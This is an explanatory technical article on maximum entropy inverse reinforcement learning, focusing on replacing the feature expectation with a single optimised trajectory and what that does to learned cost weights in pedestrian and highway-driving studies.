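# Learning cost weights from most likely trajectories and homotopy classes in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

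## What must be computed to learn cost weights from demonstrated trajectories?

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour or from its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a known reward and looks for good behaviour. People who work on robot motion usually speak of minimising a cost rather than maximising a reward, but the two differ only in sign.

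Learning such a function from demonstrations is attractive because writing one by hand is tedious. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer can reward it for matching the speed of the traffic, but must also add terms for the gap to the car ahead and for the car behind, then tune the balance by trial and error. Recordings of real drivers already reflect that balance.

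Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced a probabilistic version of inverse reinforcement learning in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). The method treats the demonstrated trajectories as random draws from a distribution in which low-cost behaviour is more likely than high-cost behaviour, and fits the cost that makes those trajectories most probable. This requires an average over everything the agent might have done. Nobody can compute that average exactly for motion through continuous space, and one shortcut replaces it with a single optimised motion or a handful of them.

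### Two people in a corridor

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each drifts a little to one side as they pass. A trajectory is a position given as a function of time. Since each person's movement depends on the other's, it makes sense to treat both trajectories as one object, the composite trajectory x. Filming fifty such meetings gives fifty demonstrations, no two quite alike.

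Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, in *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, applied maximum entropy learning to entire trajectories of interacting pedestrians in this way, so that a robot could predict how people would move around it. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later gave the approach a fuller treatment. They describe a composite trajectory by its features, which are numbers that anyone can calculate from it:

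- the total travel time;
- the squared acceleration, integrated over time, which is large for abrupt movements;
- the squared velocity, integrated over time;
- one over the squared distance between each pair of people, integrated over time, which is large when they pass close together;
- the same quantity for the distance to the nearest wall or obstacle.

For a car changing lane the list would be similar, with other cars in place of pedestrians.

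The features of a trajectory x form a vector f(x). The trajectory's cost is the weighted sum θᵀf(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + …, where the numbers θ are the cost weights. The weights determine the trade-offs between features, such as how much extra acceleration a person will accept to keep a greater distance. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm learns the weights. The demonstrations provide the vector of empirical features f̃, which is the average of f(x) over all of them.

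### Matching the features is not enough

We can reasonably require a model of these walkers to produce trajectories with the same average features as the real ones. This means E[f] = f̃, where the feature expectation E[f] is the average of f(x) over the model's probability distribution of trajectories. Matching the averages is useful because, if people care about some weighted sum of these features, two distributions with equal average features have equal average cost, whatever the true weights are. For approximate matches, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the weight vector has length at most one and the feature expectations differ by at most ε, the expected total rewards also differ by at most ε.

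But the demand does not determine a unique solution. Ziebart and colleagues point out that many weight vectors make the same behaviour optimal (with all weights at zero, every behaviour is optimal) and that many distributions have the same average features.

A made-up example shows the latter problem. Suppose there are only three ways to walk past someone, a single feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 for them, and the demonstrations average 1.5. A model can match this average by giving the first two ways a probability of 1/2 each, or by giving the first way 3/4 and the third 1/4. The second option gives the middle way zero probability, which nothing in the average justifies.

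Ziebart and colleagues choose among the distributions that match by using the principle of maximum entropy, which they took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. They take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one. The two models above have entropies of 0.69 and 0.56. The maximum among matching distributions is about 0.90, reached when the three ways have probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent. Each step up in the feature multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.43.

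That constant factor is no accident. For continuous trajectories the task is to maximise the entropy −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx under two conditions: p must integrate to one, and the average features must equal f̃. Attach a Lagrange multiplier α to the former condition and a multiplier θᵢ to the match of each feature. At the maximum, every x satisfies

−log p(x) − 1 − α − θᵀf(x) = 0.

So log p(x) is a constant minus a weighted sum of features, which gives

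p(x) = exp(−θᵀf(x)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(−θᵀf(x)) dx.

This is the maximum entropy model. Nobody had to assume a cost function to get it. The weights started out as multipliers for the matching conditions, and the cost interpretation came afterwards. A trajectory that costs one unit more is e ≈ 2.7 times less probable. The overall size of θ matters as well as the ratios between its entries: doubling all the weights leaves the cheapest trajectory where it was but crowds the probability more tightly around it. (Ziebart and colleagues and Gammelli and colleagues write rewards instead of costs, so the minus sign in the exponent is missing from their formulas.)

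Z(θ) is the partition function, the integral over all trajectories that makes the probabilities sum to one. It makes the model compare whole trajectories with each other. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A model that chooses at each junction gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each because of where the forks lie, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The drawback is that computing Z(θ) requires accounting for every possible trajectory.

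### The gradient

What remains is to find θ. Under the model, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, averaged over them, is

L(θ) = −θᵀf̃ − log Z(θ).

Differentiating −θᵀf̃ gives −f̃. Differentiating −log Z(θ) gives (1/Z(θ)) ∫ f(x) exp(−θᵀf(x)) dx, and that is the average of f(x) under p. So

∇L(θ) = E[f] − f̃.

The gradient is zero exactly when the features match, which means that fitting the model by maximum likelihood and maximising entropy under feature matching are the same problem. The formula has lasted. Apart from the sign convention, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still relies on it unchanged. (Anyone who differentiates the Lagrangian printed by Kretzschmar and colleagues will get the opposite sign, because the right multipliers minimise that function once p has maximised it. The log-likelihood is the safer guide when writing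 code.)

If the model's walkers accelerate more on average than the real ones, E[f] − f̃ is positive for that feature and its weight goes up. Abrupt trajectories then have a higher cost, so probability moves to smoother ones and the average acceleration falls. In the example with three ways past, all three are equally likely at θ = 0, so the model's average is 2 and the gradient is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Raising θ to 0.5 lowers the average to 1.68. At θ ≈ 0.83 the average reaches 1.5 and learning stops.

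If the gradient is exact, the search cannot get stuck on the wrong weights, because L is concave and every local maximum is therefore a global one. Raising the weight θⱼ changes the expected feature E[fᵢ] at a rate of −Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ), so the matrix of second derivatives of L is minus the covariance matrix of the features. L is concave because no combination of features has negative variance. (Ziebart and colleagues call the function convex, which is true of its negative.) L is flat only along combinations of features that have the same value for every trajectory, as happens if one feature is entered twice.

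If every demonstration in the small example used the lowest-cost option, no finite weight θ would match an average of 1, so θ would grow without bound. Noise in human demonstrations normally prevents this.

Each update of the weights requires a new value of E[f] for every recorded situation, because each encounter has its own starting points and goals. The other terms are easier to handle. The empirical features f̃ need calculating only once, the features of any given trajectory are easy to evaluate, and Z never appears in the gradient on its own. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes a similar burden in a related formulation, where an inner loop has to train a new policy for each reward the outer loop produces. This nesting makes training computationally demanding and unstable, especially when states and actions are continuous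 or have many dimensions.

### Where the expectation is easy

On a road map, dynamic programming makes it possible to learn cost weights without listing every possible route. Ziebart and colleagues used it to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 features. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all would have been infeasible.

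The algorithm first works backwards, summing the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each road segment and reusing the totals already computed for neighbouring segments. Each sum is that segment's partition function. The probability of taking a given turn is the share of the sum that comes from routes starting with that turn. A forward pass then starts at the origin of the trip and uses these probabilities to compute, step by step, the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying each segment's expected visits by its features and summing over all segments gives a close estimate of E[f].

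This works because a route's features are sums over its segments, so all routes through a segment can share the same calculation. If the network has no random transitions and routes have a fixed maximum length, the calculation is exact when the backward pass keeps a separate total for each segment and each number of steps remaining. Ziebart and colleagues kept only one total per segment, computed over a large fixed number of steps to approximate unlimited length, so their version is approximate. They used a further simplification to handle random transitions. For speed, they also trained their taxi model on a fixed class of reasonably good routes rather than all routes. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route.

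The corridor has too many states for such a map. Each person's position and velocity in the plane take four numbers, and a state must include all eight numbers for two people because the cost depends on the distance between them. A grid with 100 values for each number has 10¹⁶ states. Kretzschmar and colleagues abandoned grids for this reason.

### Trajectories as lists of numbers

A continuous trajectory has infinitely many points, so integrating over all trajectories requires a finite description of each one. Kretzschmar and colleagues use cubic splines. They divide the time axis into intervals and represent each coordinate in each interval with a cubic polynomial. The positions and velocities at the two ends of the interval, called control points, determine the polynomial's four coefficients. Neighbouring intervals share the control point between them, so position and velocity are continuous.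 The position, velocity and acceleration at any moment can be computed with a closed formula.

The composite trajectory x is now a list of numbers, and ∫ … dx means an ordinary integral over that list. For two people and ten intervals, with positions and velocities fixed at the start and the goal, nine inner control points remain for each person. Each control point has four numbers, so the integral is over 72 numbers. A grid with only ten values per number would need 10⁷² evaluations of the cost for one encounter and one setting of the weights.

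### Why the integral resists

An integral over many dimensions can still be tractable. If the only features were squared velocity and squared acceleration, and the timing were fixed, the cost would be a quadratic function of the control points. The model would then be a Gaussian distribution, and E[f] would follow from its mean and covariance. But the cost also includes terms for keeping clear of other people and walls. These terms use one over a squared distance, which is not quadratic in the control points, and no general formula for the resulting integral exists.

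The shape of the distribution makes numerical methods difficult to use. Smooth, purposeful trajectories take up a tiny part of the 72-dimensional space. Randomly chosen control points almost always produce two people moving erratically, at a cost so high that the trajectory adds almost nothing to the average. Kretzschmar and colleagues describe the distributions as highly peaked, and there are several peaks with almost no probability between them.

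The corridor shows why. The two people can pass each other on the left or on the right, and both are good solutions, but any gradual change from one to the other includes trajectories on which they collide. Suppose they walk in straight lines with a relative speed of 2.5 metres per second and pass at a distance of d metres. The clearance feature, which counts the pair once for each person, is then 2π/(2.5d), or about 5 at half a metre and about 50 at five centimetres. With a weight of one on this feature, the closer pass is less probable by a factor of more than 10¹⁹, and at zero distance the cost is infinite.

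A sampling method that moves through the space in small steps will therefore explore one side of the corridor thoroughly and hardly ever find the other. In theory it will eventually cover both, but Kretzschmar and colleagues warn that in practice it is unlikely to cover the space in reasonable time, even with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the density to steer its steps. They restrict the sampler to one way of passing at a time. It takes less computation to skip the integration, find the most likely trajectory by optimisation, and use its features to approximate E[f].

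## What happens when one most likely trajectory stands in for the expectation?

This shortcut is the single-mode approximation:

E[f] ≈ f(x\*), where x\* = argmax p(x | θ).

Since p(x | θ) is proportional to exp(−θᵀf(x)), the most likely trajectory x\* minimises the cost θᵀf(x). The partition function is the same for every trajectory, so finding x\* doesn't require computing it.

In his dissertation, *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation* (2015), Kuderer calls an earlier version of the method, which he had applied to pedestrians, a Dirac approximation. A Dirac distribution has all its probability at one point. In *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard then used the approximation to learn how an individual drives. The alternative was to sample trajectories with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Kuderer says takes a great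 deal of computation.

### The learning loop

Each demonstration is a recorded manoeuvre, together with the lanes and the other vehicles around it. The dissertation gives these steps for learning from a set of them:

1. Predict how the other vehicles in each scene will move. Kuderer assumes that they stay in their lanes and keep their speed.
2. Compute the empirical features f̃ of the demonstrated trajectories.
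3. Start with arbitrary weights θ.
4. For each demonstration, find the trajectory that minimises θᵀf(x) in the same scene.
5. Compute the features of these optimised trajectories. Their average takes the place of E[f].
6. Change θ in the direction f(x\*) − f̃.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the weights converge. (Kuderer adds up the features over the demonstrations instead of averaging them, which only changes the step size.)

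In step 4, the optimised trajectory starts with the real car's position, velocity and acceleration, and the other vehicles follow their predicted trajectories whatever the car does. The duration is also fixed, but the end point is free. If a driver braked hard because a lorry was in the way, the optimised car meets the same lorry at the same speed, so the difference in features reflects the weights rather than the traffic.

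One feature in the cost is the distance to the centre line of the desired lane, and Kuderer also sets the desired lane to the one where the driver ended up. The loop therefore learns how the driver changes lanes, but not when the driver thinks a lane change is worthwhile.

### What the loop minimises

These steps specify a direction for each update but no quantity that the updates reduce. We can work one out from the direction. For N scenes with demonstrations x̃₁, …, x̃\_N, let

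J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [θᵀf(x̃ᵢ) − minₓ θᵀf(x)],

where the minimum runs over the trajectories available in scene i. This is the average excess cost of the demonstrations, meaning how much more they cost than the best trajectory in the same situation. With features averaged over scenes, it is θᵀf̃ − θᵀf(x\*).

The same function is well known as the suboptimality loss in inverse optimisation, a field that infers objective functions from observed decisions. *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) credits it to Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026), it is one of the two most common losses, along with the distance between the observed decision and the nearest optimal one.

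J is never negative, because each demonstration is one of the trajectories over which the minimum is taken. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) gives the same result and adds that the loss is zero only if the observed decision is optimal. For recorded driving, this lower bound is guaranteed only if the splines can reproduce the recorded motion and f̃ uses the same predicted traffic as the optimised trajectories. Otherwise the demonstration isn't among the candidates, and J can fall below zero.

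J is also convex. For any one trajectory x, the difference θᵀf(x̃ᵢ) − θᵀf(x) is linear in θ. The excess cost in scene i is the largest of these differences, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, however complicated the features are as functions of the trajectory. (J can be infinite for some weights. With a negative weight on acceleration, ever more violent driving would be ever cheaper, so no cheapest trajectory would exist.)

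To see how the update relates to J, take the current weights θ, their optimised trajectories x\* and any other weights θ′. Under θ′ the trajectories x\* may not be the cheapest, but they are still candidates, so J(θ′) ≥ θ′ᵀ(f̃ − f(x\*)). Under θ the two sides are equal. Subtracting one from the other gives

J(θ′) ≥ J(θ) + (θ′ − θ)ᵀ(f̃ − f(x\*)).

This makes f̃ − f(x\*) a subgradient of J, which generalizes the gradient to convex functions that may have kinks. Where J is smooth, the subgradient is the ordinary gradient. The direction in step 6 is the negative of this subgradient, f(x\*) − f̃, which is the direction of steepest ascent for −J.

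J has a kink wherever two trajectories with different features tie for the lowest cost, such as passing a slow car on the left and passing it on the right. At a kink, a step in the direction f(x\*) − f̃ can increase J. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, point out that the subgradient method therefore isn't strictly a descent method, and that with step sizes chosen in advance the objective often increases from one step to the next. But by the inequality above, a small enough step brings θ closer to any minimiser of J, unless θ already minimises J.

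### The scale of the weights disappears

Doubling θ doubles J but does not change the lowest-cost trajectory, so the update stays the same. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) makes the same observation for control problems in general.

A made-up example shows what goes missing. A walker chooses how far to step aside for someone, y metres. One feature is the effort y², and the other is (2 − y)², which is large when he is far from a comfortable distance of two metres. The cheapest choice is

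y\* = 2θ₂/(θ₁ + θ₂),

and any other choice y costs (θ₁ + θ₂)(y − y\*)² more. Suppose half of the demonstrations have y = 0.5 and the other half y = 1.5. Under the maximum entropy model, y has a normal distribution with mean y\* and variance 1/(2(θ₁ + θ₂)). The demonstrations have mean 1 and variance 0.25, so the features match at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. If people scattered less, the weights would be larger. The ratio of the weights describes what walkers are aiming for, and their size describes how reliably they achieve it. From the single best trajectory, which is y\* = 1 for weights of (1, 1) and of (100, 100) alike, one can only learn the ratio.

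How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. A car that drives the lowest-cost trajectory needs only the ratios between the weights, but a robot that predicts a pedestrian's path also needs their overall scale, which affects the predicted probabilities. If passing on the left costs one unit less than an otherwise similar pass on the right, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favor of the left. Doubling the weights raises them to 7.4 to 1.

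### Imperfect demonstrations pull the weights to zero

J is never negative and equals zero when all the weights are zero, so θ = 0 is always a minimum. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (2014) likewise finds that the zero cost is an optimal solution whatever the observed trajectories.

This would be harmless if the loop never got there. With perfect demonstrations, it does not have to, because the weights that make all the demonstrations optimal also have J = 0. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, so these weights form a cone. The loop stops when it reaches the cone, at a point that depends on the arbitrary initial weights.

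Real demonstrations are not perfect. In the earlier example with three ways to walk past someone, the feature took the values 1, 2 and 3, and the demonstrations averaged 1.5. For any positive θ, the lowest-cost way has feature value 1, so the update is always in the direction 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the weight falls at every step until it reaches zero. The maximum entropy model's best weight for the same data is about 0.83.

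The same thing happens with any number of features. A step of size η changes the squared length of the weight vector to

‖θ‖² − 2ηJ(θ) + η²‖f(x\*) − f̃‖².

If the steps are small, the last term is negligible and the vector gets shorter whenever the demonstrations have any excess cost. Larger steps can keep it from shrinking to zero, but then its length depends on the step size rather than on the drivers.

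Replacing the expectation with the most likely trajectory also restricts feature matching. If the optimised trajectories had the demonstrations' average features f̃, then J(θ) = θᵀ(f̃ − f(x\*)) would be zero. No scene contributes a negative amount to J, so with nonzero weights the loop can match those features only if every demonstration has the lowest cost in its scene. The full model can match the average features of suboptimal demonstrations because it also gives probability to suboptimal trajectories.

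### Ways to fix the size

None of Kuderer's steps fixes the length of θ, and the usual remedy is to impose one. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, require ‖θ‖ = 1 when they look for consistent weights. They note that this excludes θ = 0 without ruling out any behaviour, since rescaling θ leaves the best decision unchanged. Another option is to fix one of the weights, which *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* considers equivalent for its purposes.

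The choice is innocent for perfect demonstrations but not for imperfect ones. In the step-aside example,

J(θ) = (θ₁ + θ₂)[(1 − y\*)² + 0.25].

If the weights must sum to one, the first factor is constant and the minimum is at y\* = 1, the average of the demonstrations. If θ₁ = 1, the minimum is at θ₂ ≈ 0.79 and y\* ≈ 0.88, because a smaller θ₂ worsens the fit but also reduces all costs, and minimising J balances these effects. Fixing θ₂ = 1 gives an error of the same size in the opposite direction.

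The drawback of the condition ‖θ‖ = 1 is that J can have several local minima, because the unit sphere isn't a convex set. A linear condition, such as fixing the sum of the weights, keeps the problem convex. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) uses two convex problems whose constraints exclude the zero vector but also exclude other weights that sum to zero. One could also divide the cost of the demonstration by the lowest possible cost, so that rescaling θ has no effect. However, according to the review *Inverse Optimization* (2021), minimising this relative loss leads to fractional programming problems, which are generally difficult to solve.

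None of these conditions prevents all the weight from going to a feature that is the same for every trajectory in a scene. Kuderer's highway trajectories all have a fixed duration, so travel time would be such a feature. Weighting only travel time gives J = 0 with ‖θ‖ = 1, but the resulting cost is the same for good and bad driving. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* describes a larger family of nonzero costs with this defect.

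### What the approximation leaves out

We can compare J with the likelihood it replaces. For a single scene, taking the cost of x\* out of the partition function gives

−L(θ) = J(θ) + log ∫ exp(−[θᵀf(x) − θᵀf(x\*)]) dx.

The integral measures how much trajectory space is nearly as cheap as x\*. It is large when the weights are small, because then many trajectories cost about the same, and so this term stops the weights from shrinking to zero. In the step-aside example it equals ½ log(π/(θ₁ + θ₂)), which grows without limit as the weights approach zero. The single-mode approximation drops the term altogether. (The term can also affect the ratios between the weights, which is a separate source of error.)

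Dropping it is justified in the low-temperature limit. Dividing the cost by a temperature T makes p(x) proportional to exp(−θᵀf(x)/T). As T falls, the probability concentrates around the lowest-cost trajectory. Under mild conditions, the maximum entropy objective (the negative log-likelihood), multiplied by T, then approaches the excess cost J(θ).

Lowering T has the same effect on the distribution as multiplying all the weights by a large number, so the approximation is good when the weights are large. But minimising J makes the weights small, which is where the approximation is worst.

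Zero temperature also means assuming that people make no mistakes. Kuderer says that the approximation assumes the demonstrations come from minimising a cost function, whereas the original method assumes they are samples from a probability distribution. He notes that the resulting method is also known as inverse optimal control, and says his experiments suggest that it suits learning driving styles on highways. Elsewhere in the dissertation, he says that the earlier pedestrian version "does not handle non-optimal demonstrations well", and he uses sampling there instead.

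The assumption changes what the demonstrations imply about the weights. Suppose a driver's hands are slightly unsteady. If his demonstrations are samples, some extra acceleration is expected even if he prefers smooth driving. If they are minimisers, the extra acceleration is treated as his choice, and the update lowers the weight on acceleration accordingly. The new assumption also leaves no way to judge how improbable a demonstration is, because a distribution with all its probability on x\* assigns zero probability to every other trajectory, including nearly every real one.

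### The structured perceptron

The loop closely resembles a method from language processing. Collins (2002), in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, trained a program to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The program scores a whole sequence of labels by a weighted sum of its features. For each training sentence, it finds the highest-scoring sequence under the current weights. If that sequence is wrong, the program adds the features of the correct sequence to the weights and subtracts those of the wrong one. With costs in place of scores, the signs flip and the update becomes θ ← θ + f(x\*) − f(x̃). This is step 6 with a step size of one, applied to one demonstration at a time.

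In Collins's experiments, the method made 11.9 per cent fewer errors at labelling parts of speech than a maximum-entropy tagger. This result only loosely supports using a single best trajectory, because the tagger normalises its probabilities label by label, whereas the maximum entropy model normalises over whole trajectories.

Collins's guarantees don't transfer to continuous trajectories either. He shows that if some weight vector of length one makes every correct sequence outscore all its rivals by at least δ, the algorithm makes at most R²/δ² mistakes, where R bounds the distance between the features of a correct sequence and those of a rival. After that it stops changing the weights, so starting at zero does no harm. But a continuous trajectory always has rivals that differ from it by a millimetre and have almost identical features, so no positive δ exists. Collins has a second bound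 for data where no such weight vector exists, but for continuous trajectories it is always larger than the number of demonstrations and therefore useless.

One of his refinements, averaging the weights over all the updates instead of keeping the last ones, carries over easily. He found that it performed significantly better. Averaging is a sensible precaution for any loop whose objective can go up as well as down, though it doesn't restore the lost scale.

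### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues, who learned costs for planning robot routes across maps, deal with the zero solution directly. Their method learned to follow roads from one example path on a satellite image, and to stay hidden among trees from another.

Their solution is to demand more of the weights. A demonstration must be cheaper than each alternative by a margin, and the margin grows with a loss ℓ(x) that measures how much the alternative x differs from the demonstration. On a map, the loss can be the number of places that the planner visits and the teacher didn't. In its simplest form, and written with costs, their objective is

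(λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ [θᵀf(x̃ᵢ) − minₓ(θᵀf(x) − ℓᵢ(x))].

The first term, with λ > 0, keeps the weights from growing too large. Removing both this term and ℓ leaves J. At θ = 0 the bracket now equals the largest loss that any trajectory in the scene can have, so zero weights no longer make the objective zero. They can still be the best choice if λ is large or the demonstrations contradict each other badly, but they no longer are automatically. In the loop, the only change to the optimisation is in step 4, which must now find a trajectory that has a low cost and is also unlike the demonstration. The first term also adds a small pull towards zero to the update.

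The margin also restores a scale to the weights, though a different one from the maximum entropy model's. In the step-aside example, with λ = 0 and a loss of k times the squared distance from the demonstrated y, the minimum is at θ₁ = θ₂ = k no matter how widely the demonstrations scatter around one metre, as long as they scatter at all. The designer chooses k, so the size of the weights doesn't measure how consistent the walkers are. That is fine for a planner, and Ratliff and colleagues aimed to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, explicitly taking no position on whether a true reward function lies behind it.

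Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues derive a similar objective by starting from the cone of consistent weights. They look for the vector furthest from the cone's boundary, then relax this requirement for inconsistent data. The resulting objective is an excess cost with a margin. In special cases, it coincides with the structured support vector machine, the framework that maximum margin planning builds on.

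### When the optimiser finds only a local minimum

So far we have assumed that step 4 finds the cheapest trajectory. Ratliff and colleagues could rely on this because they used A\*, a search algorithm that finds the best path on a grid. For splines, people use gradient-based optimisers, which stop once no small change improves the trajectory. Kuderer acknowledges that these optimisers often miss the global optimum, and that different ways around an obstacle often correspond to different local minima.

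Say the optimiser returns x̂, which costs ε more than the true minimum. The argument for the subgradient still works, with a correction:

J(θ′) ≥ J(θ) − ε + (θ′ − θ)ᵀ(f̃ − f(x̂)).

If ε is small because the optimiser stopped slightly early, the loop can still get J to within roughly ε of its minimum. But ε can be large when x̂ is on the wrong side of an obstacle, and then the inequality gives only a weak guarantee.

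Suppose the best pass on the left costs 4, the best on the right costs 5, and the demonstrator passed on the left at a cost of 4.3. The demonstrator's true excess cost is 0.3, but an optimiser that gets stuck on the right gives 4.3 − 5 = −0.7. The true J can't be negative, so a negative value is a useful warning that is easy to check for. The optimiser may still have missed the best trajectory when the value is positive.

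The error also reverses the update's effect on the length of θ. A small step now makes θ longer, because the demonstration has a lower cost than the trajectory it is compared with. If the optimiser keeps returning to the right-hand side, the weights can grow without bound. The result of the optimisation also depends on where it starts, so two runs with the same θ can produce different updates. The loop may then have no single objective to minimise.

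A simple precaution is to start the optimiser from the demonstration and accept only changes that lower the cost. The result then never has a higher cost than the demonstration, so the reported excess cost is never negative. Usually the result will also stay on the demonstrator's side of the obstacle. Taking the minimum only over trajectories that pass on that side guarantees this, while J stays convex and non-negative and the update remains a proper subgradient. But the loop then compares each demonstration only with other ways of passing on the same side, so it learns nothing from the demonstrator's choice of left over right.

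## How well has a single optimised trajectory served to learn driving styles?

In their highway experiments, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard gave the optimiser the lane to aim for, so it had little chance to end up on the wrong side of an obstacle. They recorded about eight minutes of driving per driver at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second (72 to 108 km/h) and picked out manoeuvres by hand. Single optimised trajectories were good enough to imitate the general character of a lane change or a change of speed, but there is much less evidence that the learned weights are right.

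### Nine features of highway driving

Kuderer gives the features in full. Each is an integral over the manoeuvre:

- the squared acceleration;
- the squared jerk, which is the rate at which the acceleration changes;
- the squared acceleration across the lane, to which passengers are especially sensitive;
- the squared jerk across the lane;
- the squared curvature of the path, since a car has a limited turning circle;
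- the difference between the car's velocity and the desired velocity;
- the distance to the centre line of the desired lane;
- one over the squared distance to the nearest other vehicle;
- the shortfall from the desired following distance, if the car ahead is closer than that.

The trajectories are again splines, but of degree five instead of three. Cubic splines allow the acceleration to jump between intervals, which at highway speed would mean an instantaneous change of steering angle.

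Some of these features overlap. Sideways acceleration counts towards both the first feature and the third, so it is penalised by the sum of two weights. Curvature is harder to separate because, on a straight road at a steady speed v, it is roughly the sideways acceleration divided by v². At 25 m/s, a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² adds 1 per second to the sideways acceleration feature and 0.0000026 per second to the curvature feature. The two rise and fall together within a manoeuvre, so they can be distinguished only by differences in speed. Because the curvature feature is so much smaller, an update proportional to the difference in features hardly changes its weight, which stays near its arbitrary starting value unless the features are rescaled, and Kuderer's learning steps include no rescaling.

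### Reading the targets off the recording

Kuderer took the desired speed and lane from the end of each recording. The optimiser is therefore given the driver's final speed and lane, and the weights only have to account for how abruptly the driver reached them.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the road is empty and only squared acceleration and the difference from the desired speed matter. The optimal trajectory then accelerates hardest at the beginning and eases off steadily until the car reaches the desired speed. If the car gains Δv in T seconds, the ratio of the speed weight to the acceleration weight is 4Δv/T². A driver who goes from 23 to 29 m/s in ten seconds has a ratio of 0.24, and one who takes five seconds has a ratio of 0.96.

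Suppose the first driver wanted to reach 32 m/s, but the recording stopped after ten seconds, when he was at 29 m/s. With the desired speed set to 29 m/s, the ratio that gets the car to that speed in ten seconds is still 0.24, nearly four times his true ratio of 0.064. Choosing complete manoeuvres by hand guards against this error, but a car that collected its own training data would need another method. Kuderer suggests an interactive session in which the car prompts the driver to perform particular manoeuvres, such as a change to the left lane.

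The desired lane already obscures when a driver thinks a lane change is worthwhile, and the desired speed can too. A driver might prefer to follow a lorry for ten minutes rather than overtake it. If he is recorded doing so, his desired speed is taken to be the lorry's speed. He then seems to be driving as fast as he wants, and the weights can fit the recording without accounting for his choice not to overtake.

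To decide whether to change lanes, Kuderer's planner optimises one trajectory for staying in lane and one for each possible lane change, then follows the one with the lowest cost after adding a penalty for leaving the current lane. It compares them using weights fitted only to manoeuvres whose lane was already given, so there is no particular reason to expect the car to overtake when its owner would.

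### What the highway experiments found

The dissertation's results come from one driver on a US highway in normal traffic. Kuderer trained on 20 manoeuvres of about ten seconds each, or a little over three minutes of driving. He plots the distance between the empirical features and those of the optimised trajectories, and reports that the weights converge after about 30 iterations.

He then compares the optimised trajectory with the recorded one for a two-lane change to the left and for an acceleration from 23 to 29 m/s. In both cases the learned weights reproduce the driver's behaviour better than the initial guess does. This is a weak test, because the optimised trajectory has the driver's final lane and speed built into its cost. A harder test would compare the learned weights with sensible weights set by hand, using the same final lane and speed.

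The conference paper also compares two users on training and test sets. This is a better test of whether the method learns personal driving styles, since data from a single driver can't show whether it distinguishes people. Comparing two drivers can show that the method produces different styles, but two are too few to show how reliably it would tell drivers apart.

Kuderer gives two reasons why the fit isn't perfect. First, the learned weights are an average over different manoeuvres, so a driver who changes lanes briskly one day and gently the next gets one set of weights that describes neither day exactly. Second, the recordings don't exactly minimise any weighted sum of the chosen features. The driver may be inconsistent, or may care about something the features leave out, and we can't tell which from the misfit alone. Kuderer does not mention the single-mode approximation as a possible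 cause. He claims only that the algorithm learns the magnitude of the quantities that affect comfort.

In a highway simulator, the planner recomputed the lowest-cost trajectory five times a second. When Kuderer raised the desired speed from 23 to 29 m/s, the simulated car's acceleration matched that of the trajectory optimised beforehand for the same task. In another run, the car stayed behind a slower vehicle until the predicted trajectory in its lane required braking, then pulled out and overtook. These runs are evidence that the cost function works in a planner that constantly replans. They provide little evidence that the car drives like the driver, because the first run mainly compares the planner with its own earlier solution. Kuderer also cautions that real use would need a way to detect when other drivers intend to change lanes, since the planner assumes they never do.

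The 2015 study does not compare its weights with weights learned from sampled expectations or check whether the loop recovers known weights from artificial demonstrations. Similar-looking trajectories are a poor substitute for either test, because an error in the weights can produce a much smaller change in the trajectory. In the simplified speed change, a ratio that is 20 per cent too high shortens the manoeuvre by only 9 per cent, which a passenger might not notice. The study also does not include passenger ratings, so its evidence on comfort consists of accelerations and jerks.

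### Drivers at a yellow light

Yang, Zhang and Liu (2021), in *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections*, cite the 2015 paper for the approximation and apply it to drivers approaching a yellow light. They also settle the discrete choice, here whether to stop or pass, before using the weights, but when predicting they have to infer it. A Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on each other, estimates the choice every tenth of a second from the time since the light turned yellow, the time the car needs to reach the intersection, its speed and acceleration, and its speed relative to the car in front. The network was right 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 83.2 per cent for a rule that every driver who can get through will do so.

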